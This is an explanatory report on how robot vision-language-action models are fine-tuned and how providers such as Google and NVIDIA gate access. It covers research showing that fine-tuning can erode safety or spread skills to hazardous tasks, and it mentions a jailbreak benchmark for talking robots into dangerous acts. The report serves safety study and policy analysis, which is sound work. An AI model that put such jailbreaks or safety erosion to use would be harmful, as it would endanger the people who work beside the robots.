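# Structured access and licence conditions for fine-tuning robot foundation models

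## How a general robot model becomes a working robot, and where safety can be lost

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on many robots, tasks or videos and meant for others to adapt to a particular robot and job. Most current examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The provider is the developer that trains the general model and decides how to release it, for instance by publishing the weights or admitting only approved users. The integrator is the company that combines such a model with a robot, cameras, grippers and safety equipment to build a working installation.

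The two most important model families here are Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November 2026. Gemini Robotics On-Device is the smaller version that runs on the robot itself, and it was the first that Google opened to outside fine-tuning. It reached its second generation in July 2026. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, makes a general model useful in a particular factory, but it can also weaken safe behaviour that the provider trained in.

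### What a VLA takes in and puts out

A conventional industrial robot follows a program in which an engineer has specified the positions the arm should repeatedly visit and their order. Most robots still work this way or under a person's remote control, performing narrow and repetitive sequences, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. More flexible robots divide the work among separate modules, with one locating objects, another planning a path and a third driving the motors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), contrasts that arrangement with the vision-language-action model (VLA), in which one network turns images into movement. An engineer can read a program or check a planned path before the arm moves, but a VLA's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, and the practical way to learn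 what it will do is to run it.

The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists three inputs: text, images, and the robot's own numerical readings of its joints and posture. The model outputs numbers, which the robot's controllers turn into motion. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has about three billion parameters in two parts. A vision-language model reads the images and the instruction and breaks the task into steps. A second network combines that result with the robot's current state to produce motor commands, starting from random noise and refining it over a few passes.

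A VLA of this kind outputs only movement, so it cannot decline a request in words. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, describe the models they tested as unable to refuse at all. The closest such a model can come to refusing is to hold still or back away, and it does this only if someone has trained it to.

### Why integrators fine-tune, and how they do it

A general robot model seldom does a particular job well enough without further training. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, explained that Google trained the first On-Device model only for ALOHA, a two-arm research robot, and then had to adapt it to a two-arm Franka, a common make of light industrial arm. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the larger model, describes extra training on the two-arm Franka to raise success on long tasks.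 The launch video for Gemini Robotics 2 showed only tasks for which Google had specifically trained the model, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google's own success rates for that model on a two-arm Franka, which are 74.2% for general pick-and-place and 78.9% for gathering tools into kits. These rates are impressive in a laboratory, but a robot that fails more than one attempt in five would be a nuisance on a packing line. Integrators therefore nearly always train the model further on the exact parts, trays and lighting that the robot will encounter.

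An integrator might have an order for a robot cell (a workstation built around one or more robots) that packs parts. Two arms at a bench pick metal brackets and bags of screws out of trays and pack them into cartons. People work across the bench, refilling trays and carrying off full cartons, close enough to reach into the arms' workspace. The factory wants to change orders by typing a new instruction. The integrator has chosen a VLA and plans to adapt it with 100 demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done correctly.

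The first step is recording. An operator steers both arms through a packing run while the system stores the camera images, joint positions, movements and instruction. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's first technical report on the model family, estimates that 100 demonstrations amount to between 15 minutes and an hour of recording, depending on the task. The operator's choices determine what the model will see, which in the packing cell is 100 tidy runs with the right parts in the right trays and nobody's hand in the carton.

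The next step is training. An integrator using GR00T can do this alone. NVIDIA's published example command runs 2,000 training steps on the user's own dataset with a single graphics processor. An integrator using Gemini Robotics On-Device must first be admitted to Google's restricted programme as a trusted tester. According to the product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, the model can be adapted to an entirely new robot with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training.

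What the training does is easiest to see in its objective. Most VLAs learn by imitation, as Li and colleagues explain, and the quantity that training pushes down can be written as an average over the demonstrations:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \,\big|\, o_{i,1:t},\, l_i\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations, 100 in the packing cell. Demonstration *i* lasts *T* moments and comes with an instruction *l*. At each moment *t*, *o* is the camera and joint-sensor observations up to that point, and *a* is the operator's movement. The probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to that movement is *p*. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements likely. The loss measures only how closely the model copies the operator, not whether the instruction was sensible to carry out.

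The integrator then tests the result on the real robot and counts successes. In Google's 2025 experiments, at most 100 demonstrations raised the success rate above 70% on seven of eight short tasks, and two tasks reached 100%. Adapting a model to unfamiliar hardware is harder. When Google DeepMind tried On-Device 2 on two robots new to the model, success rose with the hours spent per task, from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other. If the success rate is too low, the operator records more demonstrations.

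At deployment, the integrator loads the chosen checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, onto a computer at the cell and connects that computer to the controllers and safety equipment. The integrator then hands the installation over to the factory, whose staff write the robot's instructions from then on. When a new part arrives, someone records new demonstrations and the cycle starts again, so a cell may go through several rounds of fine-tuning in its working life.

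### Four places where safety can sit

Google DeepMind's model card for On-Device 2 recommends using the VLA with a reasoning model above it, low-level controllers below it, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware, rather than relying on the VLA alone for safety. The packing cell can therefore have safeguards in four places, including the VLA's own behaviour.

Training may give the VLA cautious tendencies, which are stored in its weights. Some concern motion, such as keeping clear of obstacles. Others concern semantic safety, which means avoiding acts that are dangerous because of what the objects are or who is involved, such as placing a cup of bleach beside food. The 2025 *Gemini Robotics* report gives the examples of putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. The training it describes on such cases was for its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER,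 and its safety scores are for that model and Gemini 2.0, so the scores are not evidence that the VLA itself would avoid these acts.

The VLA may work under a planner, which splits a job into steps and sends it each one as an instruction, or a separate guard model, which checks instructions or planned actions and can block them. In the packing cell, a guard could stop an order to pack an open blade in with the screws. Guards also make mistakes. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested one that checked the scene and the instruction together. It caught every electrical and fire hazard in the tests but missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away someone's valuables.

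Low-level controllers below the VLA can alter or stop a movement that would hit something, press too hard or leave the workspace. *VLPSA* (2026) added a collision filter of this kind to existing VLAs without retraining them. Collision avoidance improved in every case, though the filter interfered with some tasks. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) argues for such filters because training often trades safety off against other aims, whereas a filter can enforce a fixed limit while the robot runs.

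Functional safety is protection by certified hardware and control functions, such as emergency stops and force limits, that do not depend on the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* cites two international standards for it, ISO 10218-1 for industrial robots and ISO/TS 15066 for robots that share space with people. In the packing cell, this protection might be a scanner that slows the arms when someone leans over the bench.

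Fine-tuning a VLA directly changes only its weights. The planner, guard, controllers and emergency stop stay the same, but some protective tools read the VLA's internal signals. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* uses a few components inside the VLA to work out which object the robot is reaching for, and treats other objects as obstacles. Retraining could shift those signals, and the filter might then go wrong even though it had not been changed itself. The lower layers also don't take into account what an object is, so a force limit responds in the same way to a bag of screws and a leaking bottle of solvent, as long as the arm moves gently. If an installation has no guard or planner, semantic safety depends entirely on the weights that fine-tuning alters.

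### How new training can weaken old safety

Fine-tuning could weaken a robot model's safety behaviour even when the integrator has good intentions and good data. When an integrator trains a model to reproduce 100 good packing runs, the weights change in whatever way makes those runs more likely. If some of the same weights also carried a tendency to stop near a hand or to leave a dangerous object alone, nothing in the training objective protects that tendency. The integrator's success rate will look the same whether the tendency survives, fades or vanishes.

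It is well documented that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can compromise its safety training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises this finding by Qi and colleagues and a later replication on another model. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on school-level maths problems substantially degraded safety in two models, though less than harmful data did. Robot training can weaken other abilities too. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that teaching a vision-language model to output actions often diminishes its reasoning and understanding. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) reports that models become worse at identifying what words refer to in the scene, and attributes this to robot data being far less varied than the original training material.

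The best experiment on robots that act on instructions is by Chen and colleagues. They built pairs of tasks that need the same movement but differ in meaning, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They fine-tuned four VLAs on only the safe versions, with 100 demonstrations per task, as many as the packing cell has in total. As training went on, the models got better at the safe tasks and, at almost the same pace, at the dangerous ones, which they had never seen. On a real Franka arm, one of the four, π0, completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of their hazardous counterparts, over 100 trials per condition. In the hand-over task, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby, it completed 89% and 82%.

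This failure differs slightly from the erosion seen in language models. The early checkpoints rarely did anything dangerous because they could do almost nothing competently, so the experiment cannot show that fine-tuning destroyed an existing refusal. It shows that a new skill spread to uses nobody demonstrated. That may be the more practical concern for the integrator, because the training that makes the cell good at packing brackets could make it about as good at packing whatever else lies in the tray.

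To look for the loss of safety inside the models, Karne and Balaji trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless instructions using only a model's internal activations. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the underlying language and vision-language models, the classifiers were nearly perfect. After robot training, the score fell by 0.20 in one family of models and 0.27 in another when the instruction only implied the harm, and by 0.03 and 0.14 when it stated the harm bluntly. One of the two robot models, π0.5, carried out harmful requests about 95% of the time, much as it did harmless ones. The study covered only one simulated kitchen, five tasks and two robot models. Both robot models had already been fine-tuned for the test tasks, so the results do not separate the effect of general robot training from that of the final, task-specific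 fine-tuning, which is the stage an integrator controls. A crude classifier based only on which words appeared also did nearly as well as the classifiers on the base models.

These models may not have much safety to lose. Existing VLA training optimises only for task performance and has no mechanism to enforce safety, according to *ShieldVLA* (2026). Neither Chen and colleagues nor Karne and Balaji started from a VLA that reliably refused dangerous requests, and neither tested Gemini Robotics or GR00T. The argument that fine-tuning erodes safety in commercial robot models therefore rests partly on analogy with language models.

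Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can also make robots safer. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), raising the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 cut one model's collision rate from 20.0% to 11.7%, since a more skilful robot bumps into fewer things. The results in *MANIGUARD* (2026) are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on data annotated for safety, the share of runs with a safety violation fell for one model, from 22.3% to 17.5%, but rose for two others, in one case from 16.8% to 37.3%. Idle robots look safe, and fine-tuning gets them moving, which can raise the overall violation rate. Among runs in which the robot engaged with the task, the rate fell for all three models.

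Integrators can also train a model to be cautious. When Chen and colleagues mixed in an equal number of examples in which the robot approached a hazardous task and then withdrew, hazardous completions on the real arm dropped from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success on safe tasks held at 47.4%. In simulation, the method worked worst where the safe and dangerous versions looked most alike. Safety training can also reduce skill. In *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), it strongly suppressed unsafe actions but lowered average success on one set of ordinary tasks from 73.7% to 63.5%, while success on another set rose slightly. In *VLA-Stem* (2026), a π0.5 model trained to avoid obstacles fumbled irregular objects that the original model often picked up without trouble.

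An integrator in a hurry has little reason to accept that burden unless a customer asks for it. None of the packing cell's 100 demonstrations shows a hand in the carton or a box cutter left among the brackets, and the cell's acceptance test counts correctly packed cartons. Unless the integrator stages those situations before and after training, nobody will know whether the general model would have stopped for them or whether the adapted model does.

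## What structured access means and how it differs from open release

If an integrator downloads a robot model and fine-tunes it alone, the provider has no chance to notice what the demonstrations leave out. The provider could instead keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it, or even train it, remotely. Shevlane (2022) named this kind of arrangement "structured access" in *Structured Access*. The paper is about AI in general, with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as its main example, and its only mention of robots is a remark about self-driving cars.

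### Shevlane's argument

Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up through technical and often bureaucratic means. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and aim to prevent both intentional and unintentional harm. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building another version of it.

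Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and pass on, and a tool that they can run on the right computer. He thinks a developer can't prevent misuse of a technology that has both good and bad uses by publishing only some of the information, because no amount of information lets a user achieve only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and get everything. A developer also cannot take information back once it is out, or stop one recipient from giving it to another.

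He therefore proposes that developers let people use a model without giving them its weights. Some laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way, screening each order and giving customers no access to the machine. A developer who keeps the model can vet users, monitor their use, cut off those who break the rules, and change the rules later. OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed, and those it would judge case by case.

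Structured access is poorly suited to robots. Shevlane calls it an "uphill struggle" when the model runs on the user's own hardware, and notes that a self-driving car cannot count on a strong internet connection. The packing cell has a similar problem if its arms must keep working when the factory network fails. Shevlane lists some partial remedies, including licence keys that expire, encrypted weights that perform well only with a secret key, and weights so sensitive that any change ruins the model. An integrator could not fine-tune a model of that last kind, but a provider could fine-tune it first and then lock the result.

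Shevlane raises the objection that structured access gives power to developers with a commercial interest. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say over how others do. An integrator that only wants to retrain its own robot cell without asking permission will not be persuaded by the second answer. It may matter more to people who work beside the robot arms, since they have an interest in somebody being able to set limits.

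### Where it sits on the release gradient

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed system. In a gradual or staged release, the developer opens the system in steps, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Hosted access lets people send inputs to a model on the developer's servers. Cloud or application programming interface (API) access lets their software do so, and may add functions such as fine-tuning. Users can download the weights of a downloadable system, and a fully open system also includes everything else, such as the training data. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and audit, but harder for the developer to control.

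Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access, so structured access is not one of the six levels. On this account, API access suits structured access best because researchers can work with the model while the developer tracks what they do. Gating a download is unreliable, since an approved user can send the weights to someone else, but it still makes access harder. Even withheld weights can leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after its developer first offered it in hosted form.

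The gradient has since come into common use. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses it to show how widely firms' strategies differ, and notes that some leading firms present stricter licensing as responsible gatekeeping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale and warns against calling a model open source when its developer has published the weights but not the training code or data.

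Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that release only makes a component available, and that people's real access depends on their resources, how easy the component is to use and what it can do for them. Running the language model Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision would take at least $300,000 worth of graphics processors, so not everyone can run it even though its weights are public. Robot models are much smaller. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 2B* page, the vision-language model inside GR00T N1.7 needs 24 GB of graphics memory, which a single processor can supply. Once the weights of such a model are public, hardware costs will hardly limit who can use it.

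Other recent work is about who should decide on access, and on what grounds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, according to demonstrated safety and the risk in context. This would be hard to apply to robot models, because the general model that a provider tests is not the fine-tuned one that runs in the factory. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that both structured access and the gradient concern a developer's decisions about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead. The objection is a little unfair to Shevlane, who had already suggested regulation and a shared body to make such decisions.

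### How language-model providers host fine-tuning

The closest working example of structured access to fine-tuning comes from language models. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a version of the model on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to that version without receiving its weights. According to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference, a customer can create, pause, resume and cancel a training job and list its events.

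A provider that hosts a model can check how users modify and use it. Shevlane suggested that a developer could vet each proposed modification on safety and ethical grounds before allowing it. Solaiman and colleagues list monitoring use, limiting the number of requests and blocking a user at any time among the controls an API makes possible afterwards. They also warn that keeping the weights on the provider's servers does not by itself stop fine-tuning from overriding a model's safeguards, so the provider still has to check the fine-tuning data or the resulting model.

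OpenAI is closing its self-serve version of this service, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Other providers still offer the service. The software company Tessl names Google's Vertex AI, for Gemini, and Amazon's Bedrock, for Anthropic's Claude.

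OpenAI will keep running customers' existing fine-tuned models until it retires the base models they were built on. In April 2026 it gave six months' notice that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 would stop working on 23 October. It cited reliability and a simpler choice of models, not danger, but its policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. With the same six months' notice, a factory that depended on a hosted robot model would have had half a year to move its packing cell to another model.

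### Six points at which a provider can act

The provider of a robot model could step in at six points between a customer's first request and the end of the robot's service.

1. Choosing who gets access means deciding which people or companies may use the model, and for what. Before admitting the packing cell's integrator, a provider could ask whether people will reach into the arms' workspace and what will stop the arms when they do.
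2. Seeing the training data means being able to inspect the demonstrations. Someone who watched the 100 packing runs could notice that none of them shows a hand in the carton.
3. Running the training means choosing the training objective, the mix of examples and the moment to stop. The provider could add recordings of arms backing away from hazards, like those Chen and colleagues used, to every customer's job.
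4. Testing the result before handover means trying the fine-tuned checkpoint in dangerous situations and holding it back if it fails. In the packing cell, that could mean leaving a box cutter among the brackets. A language-model provider can run such tests by sending text, but a robot provider needs the same two arms or a good simulation of them.
5. Supervising the running robot means receiving its instructions, images or planned movements as it works, and being able to stop it. A guard model on the provider's server could refuse an order to pack a leaking bottle of solvent with the screws. The cell would still need its own emergency stop, because the connection can drop.
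6. Withdrawing access means disabling a model that is already in service. If one factory found that a checkpoint ignored gloved hands, the provider could switch it off in the others as well, provided the shutdown left the arms somewhere safe.

Shevlane's use controls let a provider choose who uses a model, supervise that use and withdraw access. His modification controls apply to the data, training and testing, and let the provider allow some changes to the model and refuse others. The release route determines how many of these controls the provider keeps.

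| Route | Choose users | See training data | Run training | Test the result | Supervise the robot | Withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted download | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Download after accepting terms | Weakly | No | No | No | No | Future downloads only |
| Hosted fine-tuning, downloadable checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Future training and downloads only, unless the checkpoint needs a key that expires |
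| Hosted fine-tuning, hosted running | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while connected | Yes |
| No outside fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, its own data | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not on the customer's task | Only if the provider hosts the model | Only if the provider hosts the model or controls a key |

A provider may leave any of these opportunities unused. A provider that hosts fine-tuning but admits every applicant and never watches a demonstration knows little more than one that publishes its weights.

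Only hosted running keeps all six points for a model that customers can fine-tune, but it makes every robot movement depend on a remote server. A provider can prevent customers from weakening the model by allowing no outside fine-tuning, but integrators must then accept whatever success rate the provider's version achieves on their parts and trays.

### Two cases on the border

NVIDIA describes the weights of GR00T N1.7 as publicly available, but the model's vision-language part is Cosmos Reason2 2B. To download that part from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a user must first provide contact details and accept NVIDIA's licence.

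NVIDIA's access requirement for Cosmos Reason2 also affects people who use third-party checkpoints and guides. deformable-bench's *GR00T N1.7*, a checkpoint fine-tuned to flatten T-shirts, will not load until its user has requested access to Cosmos Reason2. Seeed Studio's *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor*, a guide for a small robot arm, includes a step for obtaining the same access.

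Gated access need not involve much selection of users. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the owner of a gated model can approve users by hand or have the site approve them automatically. NVIDIA's page does not specify which method it uses, but it showed 876,652 downloads in a single month in August 2026. Many of these may be repeat downloads by the same machines, but manual approval still seems unlikely.

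The gate might give NVIDIA some power to withdraw access, because Hugging Face lets an owner reject any user at any time. *GR00T N1.7 Unitree-G1*, a checkpoint for a humanoid robot that puts an apple on a plate, fetches Cosmos Reason2 each time it loads, so the computer serving the model also needs permission. If NVIDIA revoked that permission, the robot might fail to restart. But the checkpoint also contains an unmodified copy of the Cosmos weights, and a capable user could presumably change the software to load that copy. An integrator is more likely to notice the gate when a robot won't restart because its computer has lost its login.

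GR00T N1.7 is therefore an open-weight release with a registration step. NVIDIA gets a list of contacts and perhaps limited control over later downloads. It does not see users' demonstrations or test their fine-tuned checkpoints, and its licence expressly allows users to create modified versions. Shevlane's definition of structured access requires control over how people use and modify the system, which a download form does not provide.

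The other case is harder to classify. Suppose a provider screens the packing cell's integrator, inspects the 100 demonstrations, trains the model on its own servers, tests it with a hand in the carton, and then sends the checkpoint to run on a computer beside the arms. The steps before the handover fit Shevlane's description of modification at arm's length, with the developer vetting the changes. Afterwards, the integrator has a local copy, and the provider must rely on the weaker protections Shevlane describes for software on users' own hardware. Google's programme for Gemini Robotics On-Device is hard to classify for the same reason, since Google admits only trusted testers but the model runs on the robot itself.

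How much control the provider keeps after sharing the weights depends mostly on the form in which it shares them. With an encrypted checkpoint whose key expires, the provider keeps some power to withdraw access, and the integrator may have to come back for the next round of fine-tuning. An ordinary file gives the provider no such control, so when a new part arrives, the integrator can record more demonstrations and train the model again on its own machine. The provider's safety test will then apply to a checkpoint that the factory no longer uses.

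## How Google's gated fine-tuning route works

Google chooses who may use Gemini Robotics On-Device. Fine-tuning goes through Google's own platform, and the finished model can run on a computer at the robot. Google has released two generations this way, in June 2025 and July 2026. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's product page still listed the status of On-Device 2 as "Trusted testers".

### Who gets in, and why Google limits access

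Google built On-Device for robots whose network connection may be patchy or absent. Running the model locally also avoids the delay of sending data to a server, as Parada explained at the 2025 launch. Google has little control over a model on other companies' computers, so deciding who receives it matters more than it would for a model on Google's own servers.

Parada wrote that Google was "initially" releasing the model to a select group because it hoped to gather feedback and understand how people used the model and how safe it was. That sounds like a trial period, but seventeen months later the limit is still there, and Google has given no date or condition for lifting it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) lists misuse among the risks, including new ways of tricking robot models into ignoring their safeguards. Google did not give misuse as a reason for restricting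 access, although knowing who has the model would presumably help it trace misuse.

Companies that want to test the models join a waitlist by sharing a few details, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*. Google lists no admission criteria there, so an integrator can't tell in advance whether it will qualify. Innovation Post reports Google's claim that it works with more than 100 selected testers, from large industrial automation companies to start-ups. That figure covers Google's robotics work in general, so fewer companies may be fine-tuning On-Device. Google also has research partnerships with the robot makers Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, and an accelerator programme for robotics start-ups.

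With so few testers, Google's staff could ask each one about its robot, its safety equipment and the people who will work nearby, but Google has not said whether they do.

Google gates only part of the Gemini Robotics family. When it launched the second generation, Parada announced that anyone could use that generation's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through Google AI Studio, the company's online service for developers. Google reserved the models that produce movement for early-access partners. The integrator of the packing cell could try the reasoning model today, but would have to wait for permission to use the model that moves the arms.

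### From upload to download

Testers use Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, a software kit that anyone can install, though most of its functions work only for trusted testers. Google says it is not an officially supported product. The kit includes a command-line tool with nine commands, four of which an integrator uses to turn recorded demonstrations into a fine-tuned model. The demonstrations are recorded at the robot, and the kit includes software for logging the data.

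The `upload_data` command sends the packing cell's 100 recorded demonstrations to Google's data ingestion service. Google then holds the recordings and could look through them. The `data_stats` command shows the integrator what data is available for training.

The `train` command starts fine-tuning. The integrator has to supply a task identifier, a start date and an end date, which presumably select the recordings made for that task in that period. If the dates include a first morning that the operator spent learning to steer the arms, the model would learn from the clumsy runs as well as the good ones. Google describes this part of the kit as a way to request fine-tuning, and the `list` command shows the available training jobs. Both details strongly suggest that the training runs on Google's computers. If so, Google would control the training objective and could add its own safety examples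 to every job.

The `serve` command takes a training job's identifier and starts the resulting model, so that a robot or test program can send it images and instructions and receive movements. The model probably also runs on Google's side, because Google includes serving among the ways to interact with its Gemini Robotics platform and has a separate command for listing serving jobs. An integrator could use `serve` to test a new checkpoint before installing anything at the cell.

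The `download` command fetches the files that a training job produces, which Google calls artifacts. Google lists downloading the fine-tuned checkpoint among the kit's purposes, so a tester can get a copy of its adapted model.

None of the nine commands runs a safety test, but the kit contains example code for evaluating models on a robot and in simulation, including code specific to the ALOHA robot. An integrator with other arms may have to build its own simulation of the bench, trays and cartons. Google could test each checkpoint between training and download without the tester noticing, because the checkpoint would already be on Google's computers, but Google has not said it does.

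### What the tester receives

A trusted tester gets a copy of the fine-tuned model to run locally, but Google does not offer that copy to the public, so this access falls between open weights and a hosted service. What the tester can do with the copy depends on its format, which Google does not describe in the kit's public documentation. The download could contain ordinary weights that any engineer can load and change, or it could be a sealed package that runs the model without exposing the weights in a usable form.

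With ordinary weights, the integrator could retrain the model for a new bracket without Google. This might not be very hard, because On-Device builds on Gemma, Google's family of open models, which many engineers already know how to train. But the kit has no command for training locally, so training through Google would be easier whatever format the weights came in.

The format also affects whether Google can withdraw access. Google could disable a checkpoint that runs offline only if the company had already built in an expiry date or a licence check.

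At the six control points, the route gives Google much more opportunity than its public pages show it using.

| Control point | What the route lets Google do | What Google has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Choose users | Admit or refuse each applicant | A waitlist and a total of over 100 testers, but no criteria |
| See training data | Inspect every demonstration that testers upload | Nothing about screening |
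| Run training | Set the objective and add safety examples | The settings a tester must supply, but not the training method |
| Test the result | Hold back a checkpoint that fails | Nothing about tests on testers' checkpoints |
| Supervise the robot | Watch only while Google serves the model | Nothing about monitoring |
| Withdraw access | Stop new training, serving and downloads | Nothing about disabling downloaded copies |

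Screening the data looks feasible while the programme is this small. If 100 testers each uploaded 100 demonstrations, the recordings would last 25 to 100 hours, based on Google's estimate of recording time, and one person could watch them in less than three weeks. Testers who adapt the model to many tasks would upload more, but software could do some of the sorting. The reviewer would also need to know enough about each workplace to notice what was missing from the recordings, such as a hand reaching into the carton.

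### How well the adapted models work

Parada reported that 50 to 100 demonstrations could be enough to teach the 2025 model a new task. Google tested it on seven dexterous tasks, including zipping up a lunch box, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing, with fewer than 100 examples. Its average success rate was about 68%, compared with about 53% for the best earlier model that could run on a robot and 80% for Google's larger Gemini Robotics model. After Google adapted the model to a Franka industrial robot, it succeeded 63% of the time on familiar tasks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*.

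The figure of fewer than 200 examples for On-Device 2 is for adapting it to an entirely new robot, which is harder, so it does not mean the newer model needs more data. Google DeepMind compared the two generations directly on two robots that were not in the models' original training, the SO101 (a small, low-cost arm) and one made by Dexmate. The table gives the success rates with the fewest and the most hours of data per task.

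| Robot and model | Fewest hours | Most hours |
|---|---|---|
| SO101, 2025 model | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SO101, On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate, 2025 model | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate, On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

On the SO101, the 2025 model finished with the same success rate On-Device 2 started with. Google does not give the number of attempts behind each figure, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 45. If there were 45 attempts per figure, chance could shift the highest ones by 12 to 15 percentage points in either direction. The gaps of more than 40 points between the generations are too large for chance to explain. The exact rate on the Dexmate robot is less certain and could plausibly be nearer 65% or 85%.

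An integrator with unusual arms could have spent days recording demonstrations for the 2025 model and ended up with a robot that failed two times in three. The same effort with On-Device 2 may produce a robot worth refining. Google still warns that the model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training data and with robots that have many joints. The packing cell, with two arms and simple grippers, should be an easier case than a humanoid with five-fingered hands.

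These figures count completed tasks and don't measure whether the model avoids dangerous ones. If On-Device behaves like the VLAs that Chen and colleagues tested, a model that learns a new job from a few hours of data may learn the hazardous version almost as efficiently. Google has not published tests of this for On-Device.

### What Google enforces and what it recommends

Google controls access to On-Device 2 and runs a platform on which testers can train it. Before releasing the model, Google DeepMind filtered the training data for safety, and ran safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm) for specific robot bodies. The evaluations tracked how often the robots collided with things, how well they moved and how they coped with unfamiliar conditions. Google does not name the robot bodies or give the results in the model card, so an integrator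 can't check whether its own arms were tested or how often they hit something.

Google evaluated the model mainly on standing two-arm tasks, and says that the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control are outside its current scope. The packing cell is within that scope as long as its arms stay at the bench. If the factory later mounted the arms on a wheeled base to serve two benches, Google's safety evaluation would no longer cover this use. Google has not said whether its platform would refuse to train a model for such a robot.

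Google leaves the remaining protection to the user. Its model cards only recommend the layers around the VLA. In 2025 these were a reasoning model and low-level controllers, and from 2026 the cards also list functional safety as a separate measure. At the 2025 launch, Parada also advised developers to red-team at every level and to test the whole system on Google's semantic safety benchmark, which tests whether a system recognises dangerous situations.

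The Decoder described these layers as built in and said the system checks commands for potential hazards. That is a fair description of Google's own robots, for which Parada explained that Google screened for dangerous requests with its Live API, an online service for real-time conversation with Gemini models, and used safety controllers to carry out the movements. A trusted tester who downloads a checkpoint gets only the VLA and has to add the other layers.

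Google's recommendation for a reasoning model doesn't fit well with its reason for making On-Device, because the Live API is online and Google offers ER 2 through online services. An integrator that chose On-Device because the factory's connection was unreliable would lose the check on dangerous instructions whenever the connection failed. The arms could stop until it returned, but then they would depend on the network. The integrator could instead run a different reasoning model on a computer at the cell, but would have to test for itself how well that model worked with Google's VLA.

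The choice of reasoning model could greatly affect safety. In November 2026 Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of 1,500 prompts for testing whether someone can talk a robot into a dangerous act. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, the system behaved safely 98.8% of the time, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, while ER 2 scored 73.5% on Google's benchmark. These are Google's own results, and they are weak evidence about On-Device working alone because they concern the models that interpret instructions. But they suggest that an integrator who followed Google's advice using ER 2, the planner released in July, would have much weaker protection than one using Argon.

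Parada also reported that ER 2 is better at noticing people nearby and can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind warned in its safety guidance for the previous generation that a similar feature was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so the packing cell would still need certified equipment, such as a scanner, to stop the arms when someone reaches in.

According to the same guidance, Google has not tried the models on every make of robot, and testers are responsible for using them safely. Admission to the programme does not imply approval of an integrator's installation.

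### Google's larger model stays on its servers

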